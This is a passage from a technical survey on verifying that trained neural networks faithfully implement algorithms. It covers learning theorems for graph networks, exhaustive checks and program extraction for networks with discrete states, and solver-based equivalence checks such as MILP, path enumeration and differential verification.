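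The guarantee applies to graphs of any size, provided that their edge lengths are nonnegative and sum to less than $\beta$. For example, a graph with 10,000 edges of average length 0.5 needs a $\beta$ above 5,000. The guarantee also covers only distances along paths of at most $K$ edges, so longer routes require repeated runs, each of which can add error.

Finally, the proof assumes exact arithmetic. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, adding an edge of length 0.00001 to a distance of 1,000 gives 1,000 again. On a path with many such edges, the computed distance could omit their combined length, even if the network's parameters were perfect. Bellman-Ford has the same problem in that format, so this failure wouldn't show that the network had departed from the algorithm.

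### Theorems for other algorithms

*Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2026) replaces the L0 penalty with a weighted L1 penalty that gradient descent can minimize directly. The training set for $K$ steps has only $K + 1$ paths. If the loss is within $\epsilon < ½$ of its minimum, every $K$-step distance $d$ is correct to within $\epsilon(d + 1)$. However, the theorem assumes a narrower network with exactly $K$ layers, and both the penalty's strength and the edge lengths in training grow exponentially with $K$.

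They also prove a general theorem that covers many algorithms. It requires a limit on how fast the outputs of the network and the algorithm can change with the input, and a finite training set with an example close to every possible input. Suppose every input is within 0.01 of a training example, neither output changes by more than twice the change in the input, and the network's error on each example is at most 0.01. Moving from an example to a nearby input can change each output by at most 0.02, so the error on any input is at most $0.02 + 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.05$. A penalty on the network's sensitivity enforces the network's limit during training.

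For graphs, it is hard to define a distance between inputs under which finitely many small graphs come close to graphs of every size. Wittig and colleagues do this for networks that combine neighbours by a minimum, a maximum, an average or a suitably scaled sum. One application is PageRank, which scores a node by repeatedly averaging its neighbours' scores. After $K$ rounds the remaining error is at most $\xi^K$, where $\xi$ is the damping factor. With $\xi = 0.85$, 29 rounds bring the error below 0.01 on a graph of any size.

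The theorem also applies to the knapsack problem, which is to find the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. This can be written as a shortest-path problem with one step per item, so the theorem covers any weight limit but only a bounded number of items.

The general theorem establishes less than the one for Bellman-Ford. It bounds the error of the answers but doesn't determine the parameters or the steps, so a network could satisfy it while computing the answers in another way. It also shows that a suitable training set exists without constructing one, and finding one may take a great deal of computation.

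For some networks, no such set exists. If a network adds up the values of a node's neighbours without scaling, it can count them, and that count has no upper limit. Under any distance that limits how fast the count can change, nodes with different numbers of neighbours are at least a fixed distance apart, so no finite set comes close to all of them. This method of proof therefore doesn't work for such a network, though the network might still learn the algorithm.

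Other failures come from the layout. Wittig and colleagues prove that a standard graph network can't approximate shortest distances if its input doesn't mark the source. In their experiments on graphs of 64 to 1,024 nodes, such a network had test errors between 0.82 and 0.99, compared with less than 0.004 for one that could distinguish the source from other nodes.

None of these theorems guarantees that gradient descent will reach a low enough loss. As *Quantifying Mechanistic Gaps in Algorithmic Reasoning via Neural Compilation* (2025) points out, training may not find a faithful version of an algorithm even when the network can express it. A network whose loss is too high for the theorems to apply may still run the algorithm correctly, but the tester needs another way to prove it.

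## Exhaustive checks and extracted programs for networks with discrete states

A tester can prove a network correct without any condition on its loss if the network's state can take only finitely many values. In column addition, for example, each column involves two digits and an incoming carry of 0 or 1, which makes 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases. Suppose a network outputs the right digit and the right carry in all 200. The first column starts with a carry of 0, and every column that receives the right carry passes on the right carry, so by induction the network adds numbers of any length correctly.

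If the network stores the carry as a real number, the same 200 tests prove much less. A carry of 1 might become 0.98 after one column and 0.95 after the next, and after enough columns the network might treat it as a 0. The argument also fails if anything besides the carry passes between columns. A network that kept a count of the columns could pass all 200 tests on the first column and still make an error at the thousandth.

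### Recursive programs and their verification sets

*Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion* (Cai, Shin and Song, 2017) gave the first proofs of this kind for learned programs. It used the Neural Programmer-Interpreter, a recurrent network that carries out a task by calling named subprograms, such as one that adds a column and one that moves to the next. The network is trained on complete execution traces, including which subprogram calls which.

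The network's memory is a vector of real numbers that resets to zero whenever a subprogram starts. In the original traces for addition, one program loops over all the columns, so its memory persists from the first column to the last. Cai and colleagues changed the traces so that the program adds one column and then calls itself to do the rest. Each call now starts with an empty memory, runs for a fixed number of steps and receives one of finitely many input sequences. The memory can therefore take only finitely many values, even though the network wasn't designed to have discrete states.

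The proof consists of checking that

$$M(i) = P(i) \quad \text{for all } i \in V$$

where $i$ is a sequence of inputs within one call, $V$ is the set of all such sequences that can occur, $M$ is the network and $P$ is the correct program. The tester runs the network on a *verification set*, a collection of problems that together produce every sequence in $V$. Addition needed 20,181 problems, on the assumption that both numbers have the same number of digits and no leading zeros. Topological sorting, which orders the nodes of a graph so that every edge points forwards, needed 73 graphs. For quicksort and a version of bubble sort, a single list of ten numbers was enough. In those two tasks the network receives the results of comparisons instead of the numbers, so one run can pass through every situation that ever arises.

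The recursive networks passed on all four tasks. For addition, the looping version was also right on every sum tried, up to 5,000 digits. Ordinary testing therefore could not distinguish the two, but only the recursive version has a proof. Testing did show a difference on quicksort. After training on four lists of 5 numbers, the looping version sorted all the lists of 7 numbers, 73% of the lists of 11 and none of the lists of 70, while the recursive version sorted them all.

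The method's weak point is the set $V$. If the tester leaves out a sequence that can occur, the network's behavior on it stays unknown. Someone therefore has to work out from the correct program which observations can follow one another. Small design choices affect how hard this is. The original bubble sort gave the network the numbers themselves, which made $V$ so large that Cai and colleagues gave it comparison results instead for the proof. They also concede the procedure is infeasible for inputs such as speech or images of handwritten digits, where $V$ may be infinite.

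### Graph networks with finitely many states

In *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024) built a network for graph algorithms that keeps one of a fixed set of states at each node and edge. After every step, a final layer picks the highest-scoring state and discards the rest of the vector, so no other information can accumulate.

The network also uses hard attention, so each node takes its message from exactly one neighbour, and the possible messages are the same for graphs of every size. Ordinary attention blends the messages from all neighbours, so a node with a thousand neighbours may receive a blend that no small graph produces.

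Edge lengths and distances don't fit into a finite set of states, so the network stores them separately. They can influence which neighbour a node attends to, for example the one with the smallest value, and they change only through fixed operations that the discrete states switch on or off:

$$s_i^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{inc}(x_i) + \mathrm{keep}(x_i)\, s_i^{(t)} + \sum_{j \in N(i)} \mathrm{push}(e_{ji})\, s_{ji}^{(t)}$$

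Here $s_i$ is the number at node $i$, $s_{ji}$ is the number on the edge from $j$ to $i$, and $x_i$ and $e_{ji}$ are their states. The functions inc, keep and push each return 0 or 1. If a node holds 5 and one incoming edge holds 2, then keep = 1 and push = 1 give 7. The network has to learn when to add numbers, but the addition itself does not have to be learned.

The number of cases to check is now small. With one attention head, a node's next state depends only on its own state and that of the neighbour it attends to, so two node states give 2 × 2 = 4 cases. An edge's next state depends on its own state and on the message, if any, that crosses it in each direction, so two edge states give at most 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 cases. The tester must also check that having the best number raises a neighbour's attention score for every combination of states, because otherwise the network might pick the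 wrong neighbour. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova checked their trained networks' transitions by hand and concluded that the networks follow their algorithms on graphs of any size.

The networks were trained on graphs of at most 16 nodes and tested on graphs of up to 1,600. The discrete network scored 100% on all six tasks at every size. For breadth-first search, the table compares it with the better of two ordinary graph networks.

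| Nodes in the graph | Ordinary network, nodes right | Ordinary network, whole graphs right | Discrete network, both measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 80 | 99.8% | 88.1% | 100% |
| 160 | 99.6% | 66.3% | 100% |
| 800 | 98.7% | 0.2% | 100% |
| 1,600 | 98.5% | 0.0% | 100% |

On graphs of 1,600 nodes, a score of 98.5% means about 24 wrong nodes per graph, and no graph was entirely correct. When Rodionov and Prokhorenkova removed the discretizing layer from their network, it did no better than the ordinary networks.

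The proof needed hard attention as well as discrete states. The insertion-sort network of Mylonas and Spyropoulos also carries only state codes and the list from step to step, but it uses ordinary attention over all the links between neighbouring positions to detect when an item has reached its place. If the relevant link scores 10 units higher than every other, it receives 99.9% of the attention in a list of 16 numbers but only about 10% in a list of 100,000. Checking every combination of states on short lists therefore doesn't prove what the network does on long ones, and its perfect scores on lists of 64 and 128 are only test results.

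### Controllers trained on short traces

A network can also keep continuous states during training and yield a discrete program afterwards. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) trained networks to control a head that moves over an unlimited grid of symbols. At each step the network receives the symbol under the head, writes a symbol in its place, and moves the head or stops. The reference algorithm is a hand-written controller of the same kind, with 11 internal states for binary addition. The training traces record what this controller read, wrote and did next, but not its internal states.

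The main network has a state vector $h$ and a separate set of matrices for each symbol $x$:

$$h_t = A[x_t]\,h_{t-1}$$

The network writes the symbol with the highest score in $B[x_t]\,h_{t-1}$ and makes the move with the highest score in $C[x_t]\,h_{t-1}$. The grid stores the intermediate results, so the network doesn't have to be larger for larger problems.

Training used 25 traces for binary addition, on numbers of up to three digits, and 10,000 traces for decimal multiplication, on numbers of up to five digits. The best networks then matched the reference at every step on additions of 5,000-digit numbers and multiplications of 1,000-digit numbers. The longest addition required 50,070,010 correct steps in a row. Another network learned to be a universal controller, which reads the description of any Turing machine (a simple model of a computer) from the grid and simulates it. It was trained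 on 75 traces from five machines and also simulated five others.

Random test inputs made the networks look more reliable than they were, as they did for the Neural GPU. All nine training runs for binary addition passed on random 5,000-digit numbers, but only five also passed on numbers that repeat a single digit.

### Why no test length is long enough

Papazov and colleagues also constructed a controller that matches the reference on every short input but fails on some longer ones. It has 14 states and counts the digits of the left-hand number, stopping if it finds a fourth. Given 1111 + 1, it halts on the fourth 1 and leaves the sum as it was. Its traces are identical to the reference's on all 196 pairs of binary numbers with up to three digits, so no training set limited to numbers of that length could rule it out. A similar 38-state controller for multiplication fails when the left-hand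 number has six digits or more.

Training seldom produced networks with such a fault. Among networks large enough to represent these faulty controllers, five of six still worked on the longest addition tests, and five of six on the longest multiplication tests. Training apparently tends to produce rules that keep working on longer inputs, but Papazov and colleagues do not establish why or how reliably it does so.

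Four-digit numbers would expose the faulty adder, but Papazov and colleagues prove that no algorithm can calculate a sufficient test length for every pair of controllers. Their argument uses the fact that no program can decide, for every Turing machine and input, whether the machine ever stops (the halting problem).

1. Take any Turing machine $N$ and an input for it. Build two controllers that, when given a word of $n$ symbols, both simulate $N$ for $n$ steps and make the same visible moves.
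2. If $N$ stops within those $n$ steps, the two controllers finish with different moves. Otherwise they finish with the same one. Both always come to an end.
3. The controllers therefore agree on every word exactly when $N$ never stops.
4. If an algorithm could supply a sufficient test length for this pair, running both controllers on all words up to that length would reveal whether $N$ ever stops, which is impossible in general.

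The unlimited grid causes the difficulty. If two controllers had to agree on every possible sequence of symbols, a program could check this by tracing pairs of states, and the 11-state and 14-state adders have at most 154 pairs. On the grid, however, a controller reads symbols that it wrote earlier, so many sequences never occur. Two controllers may differ on those sequences and still behave identically in every real run. The lemma rules out a general testing procedure, but a proof about two particular controllers may still be possible.

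### Extracting a program from a trained network

Such a proof needs a controller small enough to write down. The trained network has finitely many states on a real computer, but 11 numbers in 32-bit format allow about $10^{106}$ of them. Papazov and colleagues used two methods to extract a smaller controller, and neither uses the reference's internal states.

The clustering method runs the network on sample inputs and records its state vectors. It links any two vectors closer than a threshold $\varepsilon$, and each connected group becomes one state of the program. If one group contains vectors that lead to different actions on the same symbol, the threshold was too large, so the method halves it and starts again. If the vectors lead to the same action but to different groups, the method merges those groups. The program's behavior stays undefined for any combination of state and symbol that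 never came up in the sample.

The argmax method applies to a variant of the network in which a softmax turns every column of the matrices into probabilities. A column of $A$ then gives the chances of moving from one state to each of the others. For each column $p$, extra training adds the penalty

$$1 - \sum_i p_i^2$$

which is 0.46 for (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and 0 for (1, 0, 0). As the weight of the penalty grows, each column approaches a single certain choice. The method then takes the largest entry in each column, which gives a program with a defined action for every state and symbol.

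### Eight proofs

The table shows that the extracted programs have more states than the reference, so a proof can't match their states one to one. It also gives the number of individual transitions to check in each proof.

| Task | States in the reference | Clustering: states | Clustering: checks | Argmax: states | Argmax: checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 11 | 22 | 50 | 17 | 52 |
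| Binary multiplication | 32 | 61 | 130 | 52 | 201 |
| Decimal addition | 19 | 52 | 266 | – | – |
| Decimal multiplication | 108 | 182 | 1,509 | – | – |
| Universal controller | 15 | 44 | 160 | 28 | 162 |

Each proof divides the algorithm into phases, such as "scan towards the plus sign" or "propagate a carry". For each phase it lists the reference's state, the states the extracted program may be in, and the symbols that can appear under the head. A check confirms that, for each of these symbols, both controllers write the same symbol, make the same move, and enter states that belong to the same next phase. Both start in the first phase on the same grid. If they agree up to some step, they read the same symbol and agree at the next step, so by induction they agree throughout.

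In binary addition, the reference erases the last digit of the right-hand number, carries it left along the row below to a marker, and adds it to the digit above the marker. It then shifts the marker one place to the left and repeats. After $k$ rounds, the left-hand number has become

$$C_k = A + \sum_{j<k} b_j 2^j$$

where $A$ is its original value and $b_0$ is the last digit of the right-hand number. Adding 1 to 11 starts a carry. In the carry phase, both controllers replace a 1 with 0, move left and stay in the phase. On a 0 or a blank, they write 1 and leave it. Those three checks cover carries of every length, including the long ones that defeated the Neural GPU.

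The checks prove nothing unless every real run stays within the listed phases and symbols. The formula for $C_k$ and similar facts about the grid's layout show that every run does. For instance, a digit always crosses at least two blank cells before reaching the marker, so the proof doesn't need to consider shorter trips.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra generated all eight proofs. Programs check the individual transitions, and Papazov and colleagues verified the rest themselves. The arithmetic proofs cover numbers of any length, including numbers with unequal lengths or leading zeros. The universal controllers correctly simulate every Turing machine that uses binary symbols, on every nonempty binary input.

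The restriction to nonempty inputs matters for the universal program extracted by clustering, which can't take even one step on an empty input. All its sample inputs had five symbols, so the network never began a run on a blank cell, and the extracted program has no transition for that case. The argmax version has this transition, and its proof includes empty inputs.

### From the extracted program to the network

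All eight theorems are about the extracted programs. To apply one to the trained network, the tester also has to show that the network behaves like its program on every input.

For clustering, this requires that no further run would change the extracted graph. The researchers checked this by tracking the graph as they added samples. For binary addition, it stayed the same from the fourth of 100 inputs onwards, which is reassuring. For decimal multiplication, it settled only at the 1,870th of 2,000 inputs, most of which the researchers had designed to cover the algorithm's cases. Because the multiplication graph changed so late, more inputs could plausibly change it again.

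For argmax extraction, the condition is an inequality:

$$\mu > \varepsilon + 2\rho$$

The margin $\mu$ is the smallest amount by which the right action's score exceeds any other action's when the network is exactly in the right state. From here on, $\varepsilon$ is the largest distance (the sum of absolute differences) between the network's actual state and the right one, at any step of any run. The largest rounding error in a score is $\rho$, which counts twice because rounding can lower the right action's score and raise another's.

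Suppose a network has two states. In state 1 it scores writing 1 at 0.9 and writing 0 at 0.06, and in state 2 these scores are reversed, so the margin is 0.84. If the network should be at (1, 0) but has drifted to (0.85, 0.15), the distance is 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.3. The right symbol then scores 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.06 = 0.774, and the wrong one scores 0.186. With rounding errors of up to 0.01, the condition holds because 0.84 > 0.32.

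At (0.55, 0.45) the distance is 0.9, so the condition fails, but the right symbol still has the higher score, 0.522 to 0.438. The condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary. At (0.45, 0.55) the scores swap and the network writes the wrong symbol.

After the extra training, the largest entry in every column of the arithmetic networks was above $1 - 1.2 \times 10^{-7}$, so $\mu$ is very close to 1. This allows a lot of drift within a single step, but $\varepsilon$ has to hold over runs of any length. Suppose each step shifted $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ of the weight to wrong states and none of it came back. After about 5.8 million steps, half the weight would be on wrong states and the distance would be 1, which breaks the condition. Multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers made entirely of 1s takes about 15 million steps. The real networks may well drift less, but the large column entries alone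 don't prove it, and Papazov and colleagues state the bound on drift as an assumption.

The simplest solution is to run the extracted program instead of the network. Training then serves only to find the program, and the theorem applies to the code that runs.

Networks that are discrete from the start don't have this gap. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's network picks a single state at every step when it runs, so their case-by-case check applies directly to the network. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes a similar approach called Transformer Programs, which restricts a language-model architecture during training so that the trained model can be converted into a discrete program. Such a program may be readable but not work at every input size, since Rodionov and Prokhorenkova point out that Transformer Programs are not designed to be independent of input length. *Weights to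 Code* (2026) also builds a discrete transformer, and contrasts it with MIPS, an earlier method that uses integers to approximate the states of an already trained recurrent network. With a method like MIPS, the tester again has to show that the approximation holds on every input.

### What discrete states cost

Discrete states and hard attention limit what a network can compute in one step. A node that attends to only one neighbour can't average the values of all its neighbours. Ordinary attention computes such an average easily, and algorithms such as PageRank require one in every round. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova note that several steps can produce the average, but the network then no longer matches the algorithm step for step.

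Someone also has to supply much of the algorithm. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova took their states from the intermediate values of the algorithms they were copying, and Mylonas and Spyropoulos chose six states by hand for insertion sort. Cai and colleagues' traces had to mark every recursive call. When they included only one of the three calls for bubble sort, the network sorted 23% of the lists of three numbers and none of the lists of eight. Papazov and colleagues' traces contain less of the algorithm, since they leave out the internal states, but producing the traces still required a working controller for every task.

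Even with such traces, training often fails. Of nine training setups for the main network, five passed the longest tests on each kind of addition, three on binary multiplication and two on decimal multiplication. The softmax variant couldn't fit even small training sets for decimal arithmetic, so the argmax columns of the table have gaps.

The results are worse without supervision of the steps. When Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained their discrete network for breadth-first search on final answers alone, no trained network got every validation answer right. The best ones tended to use their $k$ node states to label distances from the source, which worked for roughly the first $k$ layers of the graph but not beyond. Fewer states would leave no room for such labels, and they argue that with only two node states and two edge states, a perfect score on sufficiently varied graphs would imply that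 the network is correct on graphs of any size.

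## Solver-based equivalence checks for networks with continuous values

A network that computes with real numbers can't be tested on every input one by one. A solver can still cover every input in a region because it works with ranges of values instead of single ones. The tester describes the trained network and the reference algorithm as one mathematical problem and uses the solver to search for an input on which they disagree. If an exhaustive search finds none, the two agree throughout the region.

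### What counts as agreement

Write $N$ for the network, $A$ for the reference algorithm and $X$ for the set of inputs. Researchers use three definitions of equivalence:

- *Exact equivalence:* $N(x) = A(x)$ for every $x$ in $X$.
- *Equivalence within $\varepsilon$:* $\|N(x) - A(x)\| \le \varepsilon$ for every $x$ in $X$.
- *Same top choice:* for every $x$ in $X$, the largest output is in the same position in $N(x)$ and $A(x)$.

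Training nearly always changes the parameters slightly, so exact equivalence is mainly useful for checking code. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) describes a tool that uses rewrite rules to match the operations of one implementation with those of another. A tester could use the same idea before training to confirm that the network with textbook parameters implements the algorithm.

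Equivalence within $\varepsilon$ doesn't guarantee the same top choice. If the algorithm scores two options at 0.50 and 0.49 and the network scores them at 0.49 and 0.50, each score differs by only 0.01, but the choice is different. Conversely, doubling every score preserves the choice but can change the numbers a lot. For Bellman-Ford, a tester would want to check that the distances agree within a tolerance and that the network chooses the same pointers.

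### Turning the comparison into a search

The solver looks for an $x$ in $X$ with $\|N(x) - A(x)\| > \varepsilon$. This is easiest when both computations are piecewise linear, as ISTA, LISTA and Bellman-Ford are. The basic piece is the ReLU function, $w = \max(v, 0)$. If $v$ lies between a negative bound $M^-$ and a positive bound $M^+$, four linear inequalities and a variable $\omega$ that is either 0 or 1 describe it exactly:

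$$w \ge 0, \qquad w \ge v, \qquad w \le M^+\omega, \qquad w \le v - M^-(1-\omega)$$

Setting $\omega = 1$ forces $w = v$, and $\omega = 0$ forces $w = 0$. Soft-thresholding is the difference of two ReLUs, $\max(v-u, 0) - \max(-v-u, 0)$, so it needs two variables like $\omega$. A minimum needs one, since $\min(a,b) = a - \max(a-b, 0)$. The tester can write out $K$ steps of the algorithm and $K$ layers of the network, give both the same $x$, and add the condition that their outputs differ by more than $\varepsilon$.

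Belief propagation multiplies and sums messages, so it isn't piecewise linear. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025) uses local linear models of curved functions, which might extend solver-based equivalence checks to templates like belief propagation.

The one-number Lasso problem shows what a solver would find. With $D = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, ISTA with step size ½ has a threshold of 0.25. Suppose training has lowered the network's threshold to 0.20:

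$$z_{k+1} = \mathrm{ST}(0.5z_k + 0.5x,\; 0.25), \qquad \hat z_{k+1} = \mathrm{ST}(0.5\hat z_k + 0.5x,\; 0.20)$$

Both start from 0. At $x = 2$ the gap is 0.05 after one layer, 0.075 after two and 0.0875 after three, and it approaches 0.1, the distance between the two fixed points. To cover every $x$, note that lowering the threshold by 0.05 changes the output of ST by at most 0.05, and that ST never moves two values further apart. The gap $g_k$ therefore satisfies

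$$g_{k+1} \le 0.5\,g_k + 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad g_k \le 0.1\,(1 - 2^{-k})$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.08$, two layers are equivalent to two ISTA steps for every real $x$, but three layers are not equivalent to three steps. A solver could return $x = 2$, or any other input with $|x| \ge 0.5$, as a counterexample. If $X$ contains only inputs between −0.4 and 0.4, three layers are exactly equivalent to three steps because both always output 0.

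The tester can also compare one layer with one step of the algorithm, letting the starting state vary over a box. This query is much smaller, and it checks the steps as well as the final answers. As in the first section, gaps of at most $\varepsilon$ per layer add up to at most $K\varepsilon$ after $K$ layers, but here the network's states must also stay inside the box. In the example, the bound for three layers is 0.15, looser than the true maximum of 0.0875.

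### Complete search

Given enough time, a complete method either proves equivalence or returns a counterexample. A mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solver first lets every 0-or-1 variable take any value between 0 and 1. This relaxed problem is easy to solve, and its answer is an upper bound on the true gap. If the bound is too high, the solver fixes one variable at 0 and then at 1, and repeats the process on both resulting problems. SMT solvers, which combine logical search with arithmetic, choose a linear piece for each unit and backtrack when the choices contradict each other.

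Path enumeration pushes a set of inputs through the network and splits the set wherever a ReLU could be either on or off. *Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (2025) also splits the inputs until both networks are linear on each part, then compares their coefficients. Its method can return the whole region where the networks' outputs differ by more than $\varepsilon$, so a tester would learn which inputs to keep away from the trained network.

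*Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues, 2021) compared path enumeration with an earlier MILP tool. Four of the tasks used five-input networks that advise pilots on avoiding other aircraft. The second network in each pair was either a retrained copy or a smaller network trained to imitate the first. Another task used networks that classify digits from 64 pixels.

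| Networks compared | Tolerance | Path enumeration | MILP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft network 1 and retrained copy | 0.05 | 167 seconds | Over 3 hours |
| Aircraft network 1 and smaller imitation | 0.05 | 85 seconds | Over 3 hours |
| Aircraft network 2 and retrained copy | 0.05 | 327 seconds | Over 3 hours |
| Aircraft network 2 and smaller imitation | 0.05 | 109 seconds | 320 seconds |
| Two digit networks | 15 | 36 seconds | 20 seconds |

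Neither method was always faster, though MILP was faster on three of the four same-top-choice tasks on digits. Path enumeration was much better at finding disagreements. Given two minutes for each of 900 regions known to contain a disagreement, it found disagreements in 890, while the MILP tool found them in 305.

### Bounding the difference directly

A faster approach calculates a range for each quantity, layer by layer, without exploring every combination of pieces. The ranges always contain the true values, so a small bound on the final gap proves that the two outputs are close. But if the tester calculates the ranges separately for the two computations, the bound can be too loose to be useful. In the scalar example with $x$ between 1 and 3, ISTA's first output lies between 0.25 and 1.25, and the trained layer's lies between 0.30 and 1.30. Subtracting these ranges ignores that both computations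 received the same $x$, so it allows a gap of up to 1.05, although the true gap is always 0.05.

Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, showed how badly this affects general-purpose verifiers. They gave two of them a pair of identical networks. One could not prove that the outputs were the same, and the other was still running after several hours. ReluDiff needed less than a second because it tracks the difference itself, a method called differential verification. Let $s$ and $\hat s$ be the two networks' states at some layer, and let $\Delta = s - \hat s$. After the next linear operation, the difference is

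$$(Ws + b) - (\hat W \hat s + \hat b) = W\Delta + (W - \hat W)\,\hat s + (b - \hat b)$$

The term $W\Delta$ carries forward the difference from the previous layer, and the other terms add the difference introduced by this layer. For identical networks, all of these terms are zero. A ReLU never enlarges a difference, so a small $\Delta$ stays small even when the tool can't determine whether the ReLU is active. If the final bound is still above $\varepsilon$, the tool splits the input region and repeats the analysis on each part.

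Paulsen and colleagues tested ReluDiff on 49 networks whose weights they had shortened from 32 to 16 bits. It proved 745 of 842 properties, while no other tool proved more than 413. On a digit-recognition network with four layers of 1,024 units, it proved all 100 cases when three pixels could take any value, but only 22 within the limit of 30 minutes each when every pixel could vary by three grey levels.

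Truncating the weights changes a network much less than training does. In Teuber and colleagues' aircraft networks, weights changed by about 0.0001 on average when truncated and 0.48 when retrained. ReluDiff was fast on the truncated networks but could not prove the retrained ones equivalent to within 0.05, while path enumeration could. A LISTA network that started from ISTA's values and then trained for a long time is probably closer to the retrained case. Differential verification tools like ReluDiff should work best when training has changed few parameters or made only small changes.

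Later tools tightened the bounds. *NeuroDiff* (Paulsen, 2020) introduced better approximations of the difference between two ReLUs. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) replaced the ranges with zonotopes, shapes that represent how several quantities vary together. The resulting tool, VeryDiff, proved equivalence within a tolerance on 150 aircraft tasks and 352 digit tasks. A leading general verifier proved it on 121 and 175, but found more counterexamples on the digit tasks.

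Tracking the differences between two networks didn't help prove that they make the same top choice. If the reference prefers one option by a tiny margin, even a small difference could reverse the choice. VeryDiff therefore checks for the same choice only where the reference is confident. If the reference's softmax gives an option a probability of at least $\delta$, that option's score leads every other by at least $\ln\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}$. With $\delta = 0.9$, the lead is at least about 2.2, so the choice can't change if the two networks' leads differ by less than that. On networks that classify particle jets at CERN, VeryDiff proved 77 such cases and the general verifier proved 18.

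The same idea also works for Bellman-Ford, where the trained networks in earlier sections tended to make errors at near-ties. If every candidate distance is within 0.02 of the correct one, the pointer must be right wherever the two best routes differ in length by more than 0.04.

*Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) compared the aircraft networks with low-precision copies. Its error bounds were 70–85% narrower than an older tool's on the two smallest input regions, but wider on larger regions.

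Other tools compare one network's behavior on two inputs. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) handled networks with one layer of 500 ReLUs or six layers of 50. The previous method had reached 15 ReLUs in total. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) also bounds the differences between matching neurons in copies of a network. Similar tools could check a symmetry, such as Bellman-Ford's response to scaled edge lengths, over a whole region of inputs instead of on sampled pairs.

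### When the network should beat its reference

An equivalence check can fail a network whose output is closer to the true solution than the algorithm's. In the first section's example, a Lasso layer with step size 1 reached the solution, 0.7, immediately, while ISTA with step size ½ had only reached 0.525 after two steps. These outputs differ by 0.175, so the layer would fail a check with a tolerance of 0.1.

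A check can also specify the correct output without running a reference. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) gives examples such as "computes the maximum function" and "implements a sorting algorithm". Like a comparison of final answers, such a condition doesn't show which method the network uses.

For optimization algorithms, the tester can ask how far the output could be from solving the problem. Ranjan, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Verification of First-Order Methods via Mixed-Integer Linear Programming*, encode $K$ steps of an algorithm such as ISTA and have a solver find

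$$\max_{x \in X} \; \big\| H\,(z^{(K)} - z^{(K-1)}) \big\|_\infty$$

The matrix $H$ rescales the last step to measure how badly the output violates the conditions for a solution. In one experiment, the dictionary had 20 patterns of 15 pixels, and $X$ was the smallest box containing 100 sample signals. The basic encoding could handle 15 steps of ISTA within two hours. The solver reached 40 steps with tighter bounds and with each search starting from the worst case for one fewer step.

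Ranjan and colleagues tested only classical algorithms, but their encoding allows a different step at each iteration, so it would also fit a network that learned only step sizes. LISTA's layers have the same piecewise linear form. For a trained network, the tester should measure the final residual with ISTA's own step, because a trained layer may stop at a wrong answer. The check would lose some of its speed, because its tighter bounds rely partly on convergence theorems that may not hold for a trained network.

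The solver could also compare the network's output with the exact Lasso solution without running ISTA to convergence, because the conditions that define a solution are also piecewise linear. Ranjan and colleagues already use such conditions to calculate how far the starting point can be from a solution.

Performance estimation covers a whole class of optimization problems instead of one dictionary and one box of signals. It treats the objective function as an unknown and finds the worst one by solving a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimization problem. This generality makes the bounds looser, and on the sparse-coding problems they were about 100 times higher than those from MILP.

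*Learning Acceleration Algorithms for Fast Parametric Convex Optimization with Certified Robustness* (2025) applies performance estimation to learned optimizers by putting the trained settings of a momentum method into the semidefinite program, which returns a worst-case guarantee for a fixed number of iterations. Training can then aim for a chosen level of guarantee. *Learning Distributionally Robust First-Order Methods for Convex Optimization* (2026) uses a single setting to balance performance on the sample problems against the worst case.

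Some researchers think the worst case is too strict a standard. *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (2025) reports that networks trained to solve optimization problems can have average errors below 1% but worst-case errors above 100%. It argues that using verification to decide which networks to adopt takes a lot of computation and leads to overly pessimistic conclusions. *Data-Driven Analysis of First-Order Methods via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) offers probabilistic guarantees instead. That seems reasonable if the worst inputs never occur in practice, but a network with a 100% error anywhere in a region does not implement its algorithm throughout that region.

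### Where the proofs stop

The two papers by Teuber and colleagues prove that deciding whether two ReLU networks are equivalent is coNP-complete, whether equivalence means outputs within a tolerance or the same top choice. A claimed counterexample is easy to check by running both networks on it, but no algorithm can settle every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. Encoding the soft-thresholding in Ranjan and colleagues' 40 steps with 20 patterns needs up to 1,600 binary variables. Comparing ten LISTA layers with ten ISTA steps for a dictionary of 400 patterns would need up to 16,000.

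Propagated bounds avoid this search but can become very loose in deep networks. Suppose a dictionary consists of three identical patterns of one pixel. ISTA's matrix $W_z$ then has 2/3 on the diagonal and −1/3 elsewhere. If all the weights stay positive, the thresholds cancel when the tester subtracts one run from another, and applying $W_z$ repeatedly has the same effect as applying it once. An initial difference of up to 1 in each weight therefore never exceeds 4/3. Simple ranges don't preserve the signs, so the bound grows by a factor of 4/3 at every layer and reaches about 17.8 after ten. Zonotopes avoid this error in linear layers but lose precision wherever the input to a ReLU or a threshold could fall on either side of its kink.

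The proof also covers only the region specified in the query. The encoding needs finite bounds on every quantity, and each query fixes the size of the problem. For a shortest-path network, one query can cover all edge lengths within a given range on one graph, but the result doesn't extend to larger graphs.

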